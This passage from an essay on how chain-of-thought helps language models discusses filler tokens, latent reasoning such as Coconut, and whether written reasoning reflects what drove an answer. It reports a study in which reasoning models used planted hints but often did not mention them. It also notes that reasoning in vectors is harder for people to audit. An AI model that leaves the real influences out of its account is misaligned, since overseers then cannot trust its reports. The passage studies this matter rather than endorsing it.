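That distinction does not hold for a long serial problem. The row of cups is content, and writing it down lets the next step use the model's full stack of layers. Filler can replace written steps only when the problem fits within one pass or splits into independent parts, as the equations and the digit sums did. This also explains why filler helped DeepSeek V3, which had no written solution and needed the extra computation, but failed in Wang and Reid's experiment, where the padded solutions already contained the steps.

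### Reasoning in vectors and images

If a written step matters because it returns a result to the model's first layer, a vector could do the same. In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues tried this with Coconut, a method in which the model feeds the vector from its last layer back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. Coconut did better than written steps on logic problems that required searching through many possible deductions, but worse on school mathematics. The researchers suggested that a vector can keep several options open, whereas writing a word commits the model to one.

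Other latent methods repeat a block of layers before the model chooses a token, which adds depth without adding text. Xie and Alanwar report that models reasoning in vectors or images now outperform written chains of thought on several tasks. The evidence for images is clearest in the spatial planning described earlier, where a picture shows at once what text would have to spell out. They conclude that models should use language for input and output rather than for internal reasoning, although they accept that this would make the reasoning harder for people to audit.

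That conclusion goes further than the results. Latent vectors beat written reasoning on several tasks, which shows that words are replaceable on those tasks, but the models that reason well across many subjects still write long chains of tokens. Vectors don't remove the need for steps, either. A fixed number of latent steps has the same limits as a single pass, as He and colleagues point out, so no training method can compress a thousand cup swaps into half a dozen vectors.

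Written steps also have a practical advantage in training, because people have recorded a vast number of worked solutions in words and symbols but none in a network's vectors. The researchers trained Coconut on written solutions and gradually replaced the written steps with vectors. A model can therefore reason without words when it runs, even if it learned much of that skill from written solutions.

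### Reasons left out of the text

Written reasoning often omits something that influenced the answer. Brauer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, who put hints in questions and checked how often reasoning models mentioned the hints they had used. The rate was often below 20 per cent, though it was much higher in some settings.

People misreport their reasons too. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason.

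Such omissions show that a verbal account, from a person or a model, can leave out part of what decides an answer. They don't show that the written steps have no effect on the answer. A model may use a hint without mentioning it and still depend on the subtotals it has written down.

### Memory and language in the medium role

Any external memory could do much of what a chain of thought does for a model. Letters are enough to track the cups, and Varley's patients with severe aphasia calculated with digits they could write down. The medium role doesn't require polished grammar either. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) reports that after 30 per cent of the tokens were pruned from models' reasoning, most of the text lacked some punctuation or function words but kept the important steps and quantities.

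Language contributes more to the choice of steps. "Paris" is a useful intermediate step because the word serves as a label under which the model has learned facts about the city. The habit of checking an answer is inherited from people who wrote down how they checked theirs. Prose can also preserve relations between quantities. When Wang and Reid masked every number in worked solutions, the advantage of wordy versions over terse ones roughly tripled, though this is partly because a terse solution contains little without its numbers.

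People and transformers also need external memory for different reasons. Brain activity can circulate, so a person can think through several steps silently, but she soon forgets intermediate results. A transformer can attend to every token in its input, but it can't send a result back to its first layer without producing another token or vector. Muttering "forty-two" helps the diner remember the subtotal, while writing it gives the model more layers in which to use it. This may explain why adults with little inner speech can still reason well, while a transformer that has to answer immediately fails on any serial problem that is long enough.
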